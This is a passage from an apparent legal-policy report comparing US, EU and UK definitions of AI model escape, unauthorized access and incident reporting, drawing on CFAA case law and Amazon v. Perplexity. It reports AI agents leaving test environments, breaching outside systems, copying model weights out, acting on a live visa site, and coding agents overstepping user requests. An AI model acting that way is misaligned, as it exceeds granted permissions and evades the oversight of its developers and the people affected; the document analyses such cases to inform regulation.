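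The bill's emergency power has a separate trigger. According to a section-by-section summary from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July version would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and would make this the only federal route for restricting a model on that ground. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". But it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm, so "present or impending" describes the risk rather than the harm. Read literally, the definition could cover a danger that exists today even if the harm is years away. The drafters presumably meant to require that the harm be close, which they could have done by applying "imminent" to the harm.

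The wording had already changed once before July. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. That draft also required no actual harm, but it had no deception clause and, unlike the state laws, did not require the casualties or damage in a catastrophic risk to come from a single incident. The July bill restored the deception clause and the single-incident requirement. Restoring the deception clause can only widen the definition, because meeting any one clause is enough to qualify. The single-incident requirement narrows it, because developers no longer have to add up the damage from many small breaches.

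In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add language on containing models because of the OpenAI breach (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). None of the four clauses in the July definition mentions a sandbox, a network or any other environment that a model is supposed to stay inside. The only barriers the definition mentions are a developer's "controls or monitoring", which appear only in the clause on deception.

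### The bills of late 2026

By early December, Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals before it, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte had not formally signed on to the new version. Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act (Targeted News Service, 3 December). Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer had a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill covered in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), would also authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models.

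The three proposals attach their main consequences to different events, so they depend to different degrees on how escape is defined. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer released an advanced model. That requirement depends far more on the meaning of "release" than on the meaning of "escape". It can also miss breaches that happen during testing, as in case A. OpenAI never intended to release one of the two models involved, so the approval requirement would not have applied to that model.

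The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal deployment as well as before release, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. "Unintended action against a third party" works as a definition of one kind of escape, and it covers the breaches in cases A and B without mentioning sandboxes, weights or deception. It doesn't cover the unmonitored copy in case G or the mining in case D, where the only known harm was to the developer. It probably wouldn't cover case E until somebody used the copied weights against an outsider.

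The SAFE AI draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". If the centre specified, for example, that a person must approve every new deployment of a model, case G would be a violation on the day it happened. A regulator could prove the violation from a deployment log and an approval record, without settling whether anybody had lost control. However, the protection would depend on the levels the centre chose, and Hashim and colleagues note that most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

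The sponsors clearly have the 2026 incidents in mind. Rep. Sara Jacobs complained in her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Beyer said in the same release that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's text, so there is time to change the wording.

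The July FRONTIER Act would have prohibited states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI, according to the summary from Trahan's office. A poor federal definition would then have been difficult for any state to correct. The three current proposals, by contrast, would not override stronger state laws. As a result, a developer might have to apply two or more definitions to the same event, and could have to report it to the federal government but not to California.

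The White House has asked for incident reports without any comparable definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October and the government's response. A model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. After the disclosure, the president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a defence official in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. Three federal agencies also published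 voluntary practices for handling them.

The visa applications help test how far a reporting rule should go. They would not be a critical safety incident in any of the three states, because nobody was injured and Hoefer's account includes no deception. Under the July FRONTIER Act, they would count only if "loss of control" were read very loosely. Yet a government would want to know that a model left its test and acted on a live government system for months. The phrase "incidents involving their models" covers this, but it also covers a model that gives a customer the wrong refund, so a company can't easily tell what the task force expects it to report.

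### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident entirely by its results. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of these:

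- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" makes this definition broader than the state one, and the thresholds are much lower than 50 casualties or a billion dollars. But Article 3(49) doesn't mention leaving a test environment, copying weights or deceiving a developer, so it fits case A poorly. OpenAI's duty to report would depend on what the agents found at Hugging Face. The best argument for a report is probably that the EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and the agents took credentials and internal data that may have included personal data. Stolen code might also count as serious harm to property. If the same agents had broken into a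 server with nothing valuable on it, the escape would have been identical, but there would have been little basis for calling it a serious incident. Case B is stronger because the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Case E is not a serious incident until the copied weights lead to one of the listed harms.

The Act also has a gap for internal models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI could invoke this exemption for the research model in case A, but not easily for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, so a regulator might have to work out which agents ran on which model. The regulator might also argue that a test becomes a real-world one when the agents reach the internet, even if OpenAI never planned it that way.

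The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, fills much of the gap on weights. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, while Meta refused. The Code's incident-reporting provisions add serious cybersecurity breaches to the harms in Article 3(49), expressly including cyberattacks and "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights. The brackets let the term cover both a model that copies out its own weights and a thief who takes them. Cases E and F are therefore reportable even without any injury. Case A is reportable as a cyberattack if the breach was serious enough.

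The Code requires a signatory to report once it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model's involvement led to the breach. Unlike the duty under the state laws, this one doesn't depend on the findings of an investigation, so OpenAI would not have needed METR's transcripts to know that it should contact the AI Office.

The Code also covers loss of control, which it defines as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signatories must assess and reduce this risk, but the Code does not list loss of control as a separate event to report. The definition is more useful than the FRONTIER Act's undefined use of the phrase, though the meaning of "reliably" is open to much dispute. In case A, for example, OpenAI could shut its models down, but hundreds of agents did not follow its instruction to use only the intended flaw.

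The Code's weakness is that it is voluntary. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code. A company that has not signed can argue that Article 3(49) lists every kind of serious incident, that a cybersecurity breach is not on the list, and that a voluntary code can't add one. This argument has some merit, and the clearest solution would be to put the Code's wording into the Act.

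Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. American officials might eventually learn from European officials about an American company's escaped weights, which the company had to report in the EU but not in the United States.

### The texts by element

| Element | California, New York and Illinois laws | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | EU Code of Practice |
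|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must keep in | Weights; control of the model | Weights; control of the model | Nothing specified | Weights |
| Boundary | None, apart from "controls or monitoring" in the deception clause | Same | None | Implied by "breach" |
| Permission | "Unauthorized", undefined, for weights only | Same | Not relevant | Implied by "breach" |
| Act | Access to, modification or exfiltration of weights; loss of control; deception | Same | Any incident or malfunction | "(self-)exfiltration", cyberattack or other serious breach, besides the Act's harms |
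| Harm required | Yes, except for deception | Only for the catastrophic-risk clause | Yes | Not for weights; the breach itself is enough |
| Meaning of "loss of control" | Undefined | Undefined | Phrase not used | Defined, as a risk to assess |
| State of mind | The model's aim, on one reading of "to subvert" | Same | None | None |
| Testing exception | Deception clause only | Deception clause only | Work before the model goes on the market, except real-world testing | Same as the Act |
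| Case A | Arguable, probably not reportable | Depends on "loss of control" | Depends on what the agents took | Probably reportable |
| Case E | Not reportable until somebody is injured | Reportable | Not reportable until a listed harm follows | Reportable |

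## How courts have read "access" and "authorization" since 1986

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal computer-crime law, does not say what makes access unauthorized, and neither do the state AI laws or the July FRONTIER Act. Since 1986, judges in CFAA cases have tried to fill that gap by asking what a program's designers intended, whether an employee was loyal, what a website's terms forbade and whether a password blocked access. If an AI law leaves the same gap, courts will probably apply the same flawed tests.

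### A circular definition

Congress passed the first version of the law in 1984. It covered only a narrow range of government and financial computers (Berris 2023, *Cybercrime and the Law*). Congress rewrote it in 1986 and has widened it many times since. Courts now apply it to practically any device connected to the internet.

The CFAA provision at issue in most of the leading cases punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information by doing so. Congress never defined "access" or "without authorization", but it defined "exceeds authorized access" as accessing a computer "with authorization" and using that access to obtain or alter information that the person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Berris points out that this definition depends on the meaning of "with authorization", which the CFAA also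 leaves undefined.

Congress seems to have meant "without authorization" for outsiders, such as hackers, and "exceeds authorized access" for insiders who go further than they should. The same words apply in criminal prosecutions and private lawsuits, and courts have to read them the same way in both. As a result, many of the decisions on what counts as a federal crime come from lawsuits by companies against former employees.

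The 1984 text expressly covered people who had permission to use a computer but used it "for purposes to which such authorization does not extend". Congress deleted those words in 1986, and for the next 35 years lawyers argued over whether the law still covered such people.

### Intended function and the Morris worm

The first major appeal under the CFAA involved a program that spread further than its author intended. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. He had designed it to spread quietly, but he underestimated how often it would reinfect the same machines, and computers crashed at universities and military sites across the country. He and a friend sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but the clogged network delayed them until it was too late.

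Morris had accounts at several universities, and the provision he was charged under then covered only access without authorization. He argued that he had at most exceeded his authorized access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the federal appeals court in New York disagreed. His worm had entered computers through flaws in two ordinary programs, one for email and one for looking up information about users. Morris was allowed to use both programs, but the court said he had not used them "in any way related to their intended function" and treated the flaws as a special, unauthorized way into the computers.

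This intended-function test works well for exploits of this sort, because hardly anybody thinks a bug in a mail program gives people permission to exploit it. But it works badly for harmless improvisation, because people constantly use software in ways its designers never planned, and the designer, the owner and the administrator may have intended different things. On a literal reading of *Morris*, the agents' message board in case A was unauthorized even before they had exploited any flaw.

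### Disloyal employees and forbidden purposes

In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that an employee's disloyalty had ended his permission to use a work laptop. Jacob Citrin's employer, a property business, had lent him the laptop to record data about possible acquisitions. He decided to quit and go into business for himself, in breach of his contract. Before returning the laptop, he deleted the data and ran a program that made the files unrecoverable. The court reasoned that his permission came from his role as the company's agent, which his breach of loyalty had ended.

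The result seems fair, since Citrin had destroyed his employer's files. But under this rule, employees lose authorization when their intentions change, even if the employer gives no notice and nothing on the computer changes. An employee who checks a work calendar after secretly accepting a competitor's offer might be committing a federal crime. A court must also establish what the employee was thinking, and when, before it can decide whether access was authorized.

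The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and much of the western United States, rejected *Citrin* in *LVRC Holdings v. Brekka* (2009). Christopher Brekka had emailed documents from the addiction treatment centre where he worked to his own and his wife's accounts. The centre had no rule against this. The court held that an employee acts without authorization only if the employer never gave permission to use the computer at all, or has withdrawn that permission. Because the CFAA is a criminal statute, the judges thought an employee should be able to tell from the employer's decisions, rather than from the law of agency, when permission ends.

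*Brekka* puts the burden of ending access on the employer, who is best placed to do it. An employer who forgets to close an account may therefore have given a departing worker permission by accident. The case also shows that a login may not prove who used the account. Somebody used Brekka's credentials after he left, but the centre could not establish that it was him.

Courts then split over insiders who were allowed to open a database but did so for a forbidden reason. The Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010) and the Fifth Circuit in *United States v. John* (2010) upheld convictions. The Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Nosal* (2012), known as *Nosal I*, and the Second Circuit in *United States v. Valle* (2015) held that such conduct was not a CFAA crime.

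| Decision | What the insider did | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| *Rodriguez* (2010) | A Social Security employee looked up the records of 17 people for personal reasons | Conviction upheld |
| *John* (2010) | A Citigroup account manager passed customers' account details to a relative for use in fraud | Conviction upheld |
| *Nosal I* (2012) | Employees of a recruitment firm downloaded confidential contacts for a former colleague who was starting a rival business | Charges dismissed |
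| *Valle* (2015) | A New York police officer looked up a woman he knew in a police database, with no police reason | Conviction reversed |

*Rodriguez* and *Valle* have nearly the same facts and opposite results. In *Rodriguez*, the Eleventh Circuit relied on the Social Security Administration's policy, which forbade looking up records without a business reason. The Fifth Circuit was somewhat more careful in *John*, holding that permission may include limits on use, at least where the employee knows, or should know, that the access would further a crime. This protects someone who shops online at work, but it makes the meaning of authorization depend on whether there was a second crime, which prosecutors can normally charge anyway.

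In *Nosal I*, the Ninth Circuit held that exceeding authorized access "does not extend to violations of use restrictions". The court reasoned that otherwise any employer could make chatting or playing games at work a federal offence by banning it in a computer policy. In *Valle*, the Second Circuit found the text of the CFAA ambiguous and applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

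The narrow reading is better for a crime defined by access, even though it leaves real abuses outside the statute. A government employee who uses official records to follow people's private lives, for example, has done something worse than playing games at work. But legislators can punish the misuse of records directly, as privacy and trade-secret laws already do.

### Terms of service and fair notice

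*United States v. Drew* (2009) tested whether breaking a website's terms of service makes access unauthorized. Lori Drew, a Missouri mother, helped create a false MySpace profile of a teenage boy, which was used to befriend and then torment Megan Meier, a 13-year-old girl who killed herself. Prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace had its servers, argued that Drew had accessed those servers without authorization because MySpace's terms required truthful information. A jury convicted her of misdemeanours under the CFAA.

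Judge George Wu threw out the verdict. He accepted that breaking a website's terms could make access unauthorized, but held that the statute would be unconstitutionally vague if any deliberate breach were enough for a crime. Ordinary people don't expect a broken contract to be criminal, and hardly anyone reads the terms. The terms may also be unclear, and the website can change them at any time. Prosecutors could choose to charge almost anyone who had ever given a false age online.

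The prosecutors' theory had some precedent. In *EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer*, a 2003 civil case, the First Circuit had said that "an explicit statement on the website restricting access" could establish a lack of authorization. But companies write their terms to protect themselves in as many situations as possible, and legislators don't write criminal laws that way, or at least shouldn't.

### Van Buren and the gates

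The Supreme Court took up the question in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). In an FBI sting, a local man offered Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, about $5,000 to look up a licence plate in a police database. Van Buren ran the search with his own valid credentials, although his training had made clear that officers could not use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the Eleventh Circuit, following *Rodriguez*, upheld the conviction.

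The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion relies heavily on the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" covered all the circumstances, including Van Buren's reason for searching. Barrett read it as referring only to the method the definition had already mentioned, which is using a computer that one has permission to access. On this reading, an employee who uses a valid login to get into an off-limits folder breaks the law, but one who opens a permitted folder for a bad reason does not.

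Berris quotes the resulting test, "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", under which a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and either can or cannot enter particular areas within it. The rule for insiders so has the same form as the rule for outsiders. The gate was up for Van Buren because he could retrieve licence-plate records, and his motive was irrelevant.

Barrett also found it odd to read purposes back into the statute when Congress had removed the reference to them in 1986. She objected that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of people who break workplace computer rules, and would make guilt depend on how an employer phrased a policy. For example, one police department might forbid using the database for private ends, while another forbids using information from it for private ends. The rules have almost the same aim, but on the government's theory only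 breaking the first would be a CFAA crime.

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, argued that permission in ordinary property law is nearly always limited to a purpose. A parking valet may drive a customer's car to a parking space, but not take it on a joyride. Someone entitled to pull a fire alarm during a fire may not pull it to get out of a meeting. Thomas also doubted that the government's reading would catch millions of people, because a defendant must exceed authorized access intentionally, and that requirement might protect someone who did what everybody at the office did.

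The dissent is very persuasive as an account of what people ordinarily mean by permission. A homeowner who lets a plumber in to fix a sink has not invited the plumber to read the mail. But as a rule for criminal cases, the dissent's reading brings back most of the problems in *Citrin* and *Rodriguez*, because the limits of a purpose are often unwritten. Telling a jury that everyone at the office did it is a risky defence.

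In footnote 8, the majority declined to decide whether the test depends only on technological limits or also on "limits contained in contracts or policies". Berris reads the decision as ruling out liability for merely breaking terms that restrict the purposes of access. But an employer could present a restriction on purpose as a restriction on entry by writing, for example, that "officers may not enter this database unless they have an open investigation". If a sentence like this counts as a gate, Van Buren would have been guilty if his department's manual had used that wording. Barrett complained about similar arbitrariness, and it is a strong reason for courts not to treat contract terms as gates in criminal cases.

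### Code, contract and norms

There are three main accounts of what a gate might be. On the contract-based account, the owner's written terms set the limits, as prosecutors argued in *Drew*. Orin Kerr, a law professor, developed the leading versions of the other two.

Kerr set out the code-based account in *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003). Under this account, a user acts without authorization only by getting around a restriction built into the software. The user usually does this either by posing as somebody with greater rights, for instance by entering a stolen password, or by exploiting a flaw that makes a program give away more than it should. In either case, the intruder very likely knows that this is a break-in. The owner has to build a barrier and can't create a crime just by adding terms to a web page. A court can examine the barrier without asking about loyalty or motive, and the owner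 can still sue for breach of contract if a customer has only broken a promise.

However, code alone doesn't determine what counts as a gate, because the code permits every intrusion that succeeds. The mail program that Morris exploited ran exactly as its code was written, so calling this a circumvention depends on a shared understanding of what mail programs are for. Kerr's later article, *Norms of Computer Trespass* (2016), starts from this problem. Physical trespass also depends on shared understanding. People know that they may enter a shop through an unlocked door during business hours, but not a private house through an unlocked front door, or any building through its chimney.

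Kerr argued that the web is open by default, since anyone who publishes a page expects strangers to read it. In his view, bypassing a requirement to prove one's identity, such as a password, makes access unauthorized, but bypassing a measure that only slows or inconveniences visitors, such as a block on one internet address, does not. A friend who borrows a password is authorized only when using it on the account holder's behalf. Kerr's norms-based account mostly agrees with the code-based one on passwords, and it also explains why a password matters more than an address block.

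Its weakness is that norms take time to form. People have known for decades what a password is for, but they have not agreed on whether an AI agent may shop with its user's password. A court that announces a norm for AI agents in 2026 is in practice making one, which the losing party could not have known beforehand.

Lower courts have used all three accounts since *Van Buren*. Berris describes two decisions from the federal trial court in Utah. In *Vox Marketing Group v. Prodigy Promos* (2021), a visitor had found unprotected pages by guessing their addresses. Reasoning from norms, the court held that a jury could find this unauthorized if the visitor believed, from the obviously sensitive contents, that the owner had meant to put the pages behind a password. In *ACI Payments v. Conservice* (2022), the same court accepted that a breach of terms of service, combined with several cease-and-desist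 letters, could make access unauthorized. The Ninth Circuit has come much closer to requiring a password.

### Permission from one person and refusal from another

The remaining disputes involve someone who had permission from a user but not from the computer's owner. After *Nosal I*, prosecutors continued with charges over what David Nosal and his associates did after leaving the recruitment firm. The firm had cancelled their logins, so they used the password of Nosal's former assistant, who still worked there and gave it to them willingly. In *Nosal II* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions because the firm had revoked the former employees' access and the assistant had no authority to restore it.

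Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented because he thought the majority's reasoning could criminalize sharing passwords with relatives. The majority replied that the case was about former employees whose access the firm had expressly revoked. But revocation explains only why these defendants had lost permission, not why an account holder's consent isn't enough to authorize access. The same problem arises for a husband who logs in to his wife's bank account at her request, since he never had the bank's permission.

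A week later, in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit gave the account holder's consent some weight. Power ran a website that gathered a user's social media accounts in one place. With its users' consent, it entered their Facebook accounts and sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, and Power switched to other addresses. The court held that Power could reasonably have thought at first that its users' consent was enough, but that after the letter it needed Facebook's permission too. According to Mondaq's summary of the rule, a platform has the right to revoke a third party's access even where users have voluntarily shared their credentials.

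The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and then arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The friend has consented, but the bank can still order the visitor to leave. The comparison is helpful because it separates permission to access the box's contents from permission to enter the building. But the shotgun makes the computer owner's refusal look more reasonable than it may be, since a bank could use the same power to exclude a customer's accountant.

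A cease-and-desist letter tells a particular person to stop, whereas users may never read the terms of service. But the letter, like the terms, is only a statement by the owner. After *Power Ventures*, a large company could use such letters to choose which competitors would be committing a federal crime if they kept accessing its computers.

*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) limited a computer owner's power to withdraw permission. hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about their staff, and LinkedIn sent it a cease-and-desist letter. According to Berris, the Ninth Circuit sorted computers into three groups: those anyone can access without permission, those that require permission where it has been given, and those that require permission where it has not. Public web pages belong in the first group, so they have "no gates to lift or lower in the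 first place". LinkedIn could not withdraw permission to view public profiles because nobody had needed it. A later trial court decision, *Meta Platforms v. BrandTotal* (2022), applied this reasoning even where the owner used technical measures to block particular visitors.

This rule is easy to apply because anyone can see whether a page requires a password. It works less well for an owner who wants to let in the public but exclude one abusive machine. That owner may still have a contract claim. In November 2022, a trial court ruled that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the two companies settled the next month.

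### Amazon v. Perplexity

AI agents have revived the problem in *Power Ventures*. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an AI assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon (2025) wrote to Perplexity on 31 October 2025 that Perplexity had no authorization to access customer accounts with "disguised or obscured" agents, and sued four days later. The complaint alleged that Comet passed itself off as Google's Chrome browser, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

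On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorized the access, whatever its customers had permitted. This is essentially the rule from *Power Ventures*, and she probably could not have avoided applying it to the question of permission. The Ninth Circuit paused the order later that month.

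According to a news report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested at the appeal hearing in June that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August the court lifted the order, holding that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers. It did not decide whose permission counted. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how the assistant works. The browser on the user's own computer fetches a page from Amazon. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction, such as which item to select. The assistant then carries it out on the page. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's.

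The court thought the user was the one accessing Amazon, so Perplexity had not used the assistant to gain access itself. The assistant could not be the one accessing Amazon either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court read "whoever" to mean a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that however advanced the assistant is, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also relied on lenity, because if Perplexity's access was illegal, customers who had asked it to shop for them might be criminals too.

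Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court distinguished *Power Ventures* because Power's own systems had sent messages on Facebook's platform. The result could therefore be different if the AI company had more control, or if its servers contacted the website's servers directly.

That makes the rule easy to evade. Two companies could sell assistants that do the same things to the same accounts, and only the one whose messages travel through the customer's laptop would be safe. Wilson Sonsini already advises companies that run AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their tools visit. This is sound advice for a client, but websites don't benefit from the change in routing.

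The ruling also leaves it unclear when an AI company is responsible for its product. Eric Goldman, a law professor who also commented on the case, warned that a company might cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" by doing too much for its users. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, supported Amazon's request for a rehearing. It complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

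The Ninth Circuit said expressly that it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and it did not rule out tort claims. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court refused to rehear the case. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). If the court was wrong about how the assistant worked, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity for long. Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026), updated on 29 November, describes the case as returning to the trial court, with no final judgment.

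Amazon has meanwhile resorted to its contracts with users. In September it blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and told customers in a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions of use they had accepted. The appeals court had said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms with users. So Amazon's clearest remaining claim may be against its own customers, whom it presumably doesn't want to sue.

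The holding that only a person can access a computer is the part of the decision that matters most for AI escape. A user had asked Perplexity's assistant to shop, but nobody asked the agents in case A to enter Hugging Face's systems. A court following this reasoning would therefore have to find a person to treat as the one who accessed them.

### The British alternative

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 settles several questions that Congress left open. A person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows it. Access includes copying, moving, altering or using the data. It is unauthorized if the person is not entitled to control access "of the kind in question" and lacks the consent of someone who is.

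The courts still had trouble with this wording. In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), two police officers had an operator look up the owners of two cars on the Police National Computer for private reasons. The High Court held that they had not committed the offence, because police officers were entitled to control access to such data, even if they abused that position. The facts and result closely resemble those of *Van Buren*. But the court had confused permission to see data with authority to decide who may see it.

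The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, corrected this two years later in a case about the extradition of a man named Allison to the United States. Joan Ojomo, a credit analyst at American Express in Florida, was authorized to open the customer accounts assigned to her. She also opened others and passed on the details, which Allison and others allegedly used to make false cards and withdraw about $1 million. A lower court had reasoned that she was entitled to access that kind of data. The Lords held that permission to open some accounts did not extend to similar ones, and that controlling access means having the power to authorize and forbid it. They thought the result in *Bignell* was probably right, though not the reasoning.

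*Allison* closely resembles Barrett's example of the two folders. Neither fully settles whether purpose matters, since an employer could still try to define a "kind" of access by the reason for it. But unlike the CFAA, the British Act requires a court to ask who was entitled to give permission. It also protects someone who honestly believed that the access was allowed.

The British wording applies to whoever causes a computer to act, so it might have made the routing of messages less important in the Perplexity case. This is uncertain, though, because California's computer-crime law also covers causing access, and the Ninth Circuit reached the same result under it.

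### Four drafting lessons

The statute should define "gate." Legislators could limit the word to a technical barrier that requires proof of identity or permission, or they could include written instructions. Either can be reasonable, depending on the penalty. If the statute leaves the choice open, as the Supreme Court did in footnote 8, the first company to reach court will be arguing about conduct that has already happened. If instructions count, the statute should require them to be specific and to reach the person responsible beforehand, since the terms in *Drew* failed on both points.

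The definition should also specify who can authorize access. *Nosal II*, *Power Ventures* and the Perplexity case all arose because an account holder consented to access and the computer's owner did not. A clause could provide that permission must come from whoever has the right to control access to that computer, and state whether a user may pass that permission on to another person or to software. Without such a clause, courts are left to rely on analogies to physical access.

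A statute can settle in one sentence whether purpose affects authorization. "Access is authorized whatever its purpose" would enact *Van Buren*. A legislature that prefers the dissent can write "access is authorized only for the purposes stated in the permission", and should then require that someone has actually stated them. Either sentence would be better than deleting an old phrase and relying on judges to notice, as Congress did in 1986.

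Permission has to end in a way that people can observe. In *Citrin* it ended with a change in an employee's state of mind, and in *Power Ventures* it ended when a letter arrived. A statute can list the events that end permission, such as a cancelled credential, a written notice or the expiry of a stated period, and fix when each takes effect. It should also specify whether a clear notice to stay out overrides a password that somebody forgot to cancel, because under *Brekka* the employer's oversight may leave access authorized.

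## Definitions built on permission

A legislature in a hurry could define escape with the central idea of computer-crime law, which is permission. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill on emergency shutdowns, already uses the words "without authorization", and federal prosecutors have orders to apply the same idea to AI agents. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the US Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, including those who employ AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose. But that order is about people who use agents as tools. A definition of escape also has to cover an agent that nobody told to break in. A first attempt might read:

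> An AI system escapes when it accesses a computer, an account or data without authorization from the developer or operator of that system.

The operator, which some laws call the deployer, is the organisation that puts the system to use. The clause fairly clearly covers the Hugging Face breach in case A. Its coverage is less certain in case E, where a model's weights end up on an outside server. The agent had permission to read the weights, and a cloud company had willingly rented it the server, so a lawyer could argue that it never accessed anything without authorization, even though it clearly lacked permission to move the weights. Britain's Computer Misuse Act avoids this argument by treating copying and moving data as forms of access, and the clause should do the same.

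The harder word is "authorization", because an agent can receive permission in at least five ways.

### How an agent gets permission

The most concrete permissions are credentials and access rules, which engineers can make very narrow. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys designs in which a signed credential covers only a specific request, or an intermediary keeps the real password so that the agent never holds anything it could reuse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) contrasts these with unscoped delegation, which gives an agent authority that carries over from one task to the next. It also describes "authority drift", in which the permission an agent can exercise becomes broader, harder to trace or longer-lasting than the one it was originally given.

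In practice, people grant agents very broad permissions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of the company's coding agent had written a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking, and many of those rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. When the agent did ask, users approved 97% of its requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic published these figures to promote an automated substitute for human approval, so it had a reason to show human approval at its worst. Still, a court should be careful about treating a click on "approve" as a considered grant of permission.

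Operators also give standing instructions through settings and through a system prompt, which is text the model receives before any user's request. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. The settings list which code repositories, cloud storage and internal services this checker should treat as trusted. By default, it treats only the repository the user is working in as trusted.

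User requests are usually much vaguer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Anthropic's checker treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. In a test on 52 real cases of agents overstepping, the checker still let 17% through. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

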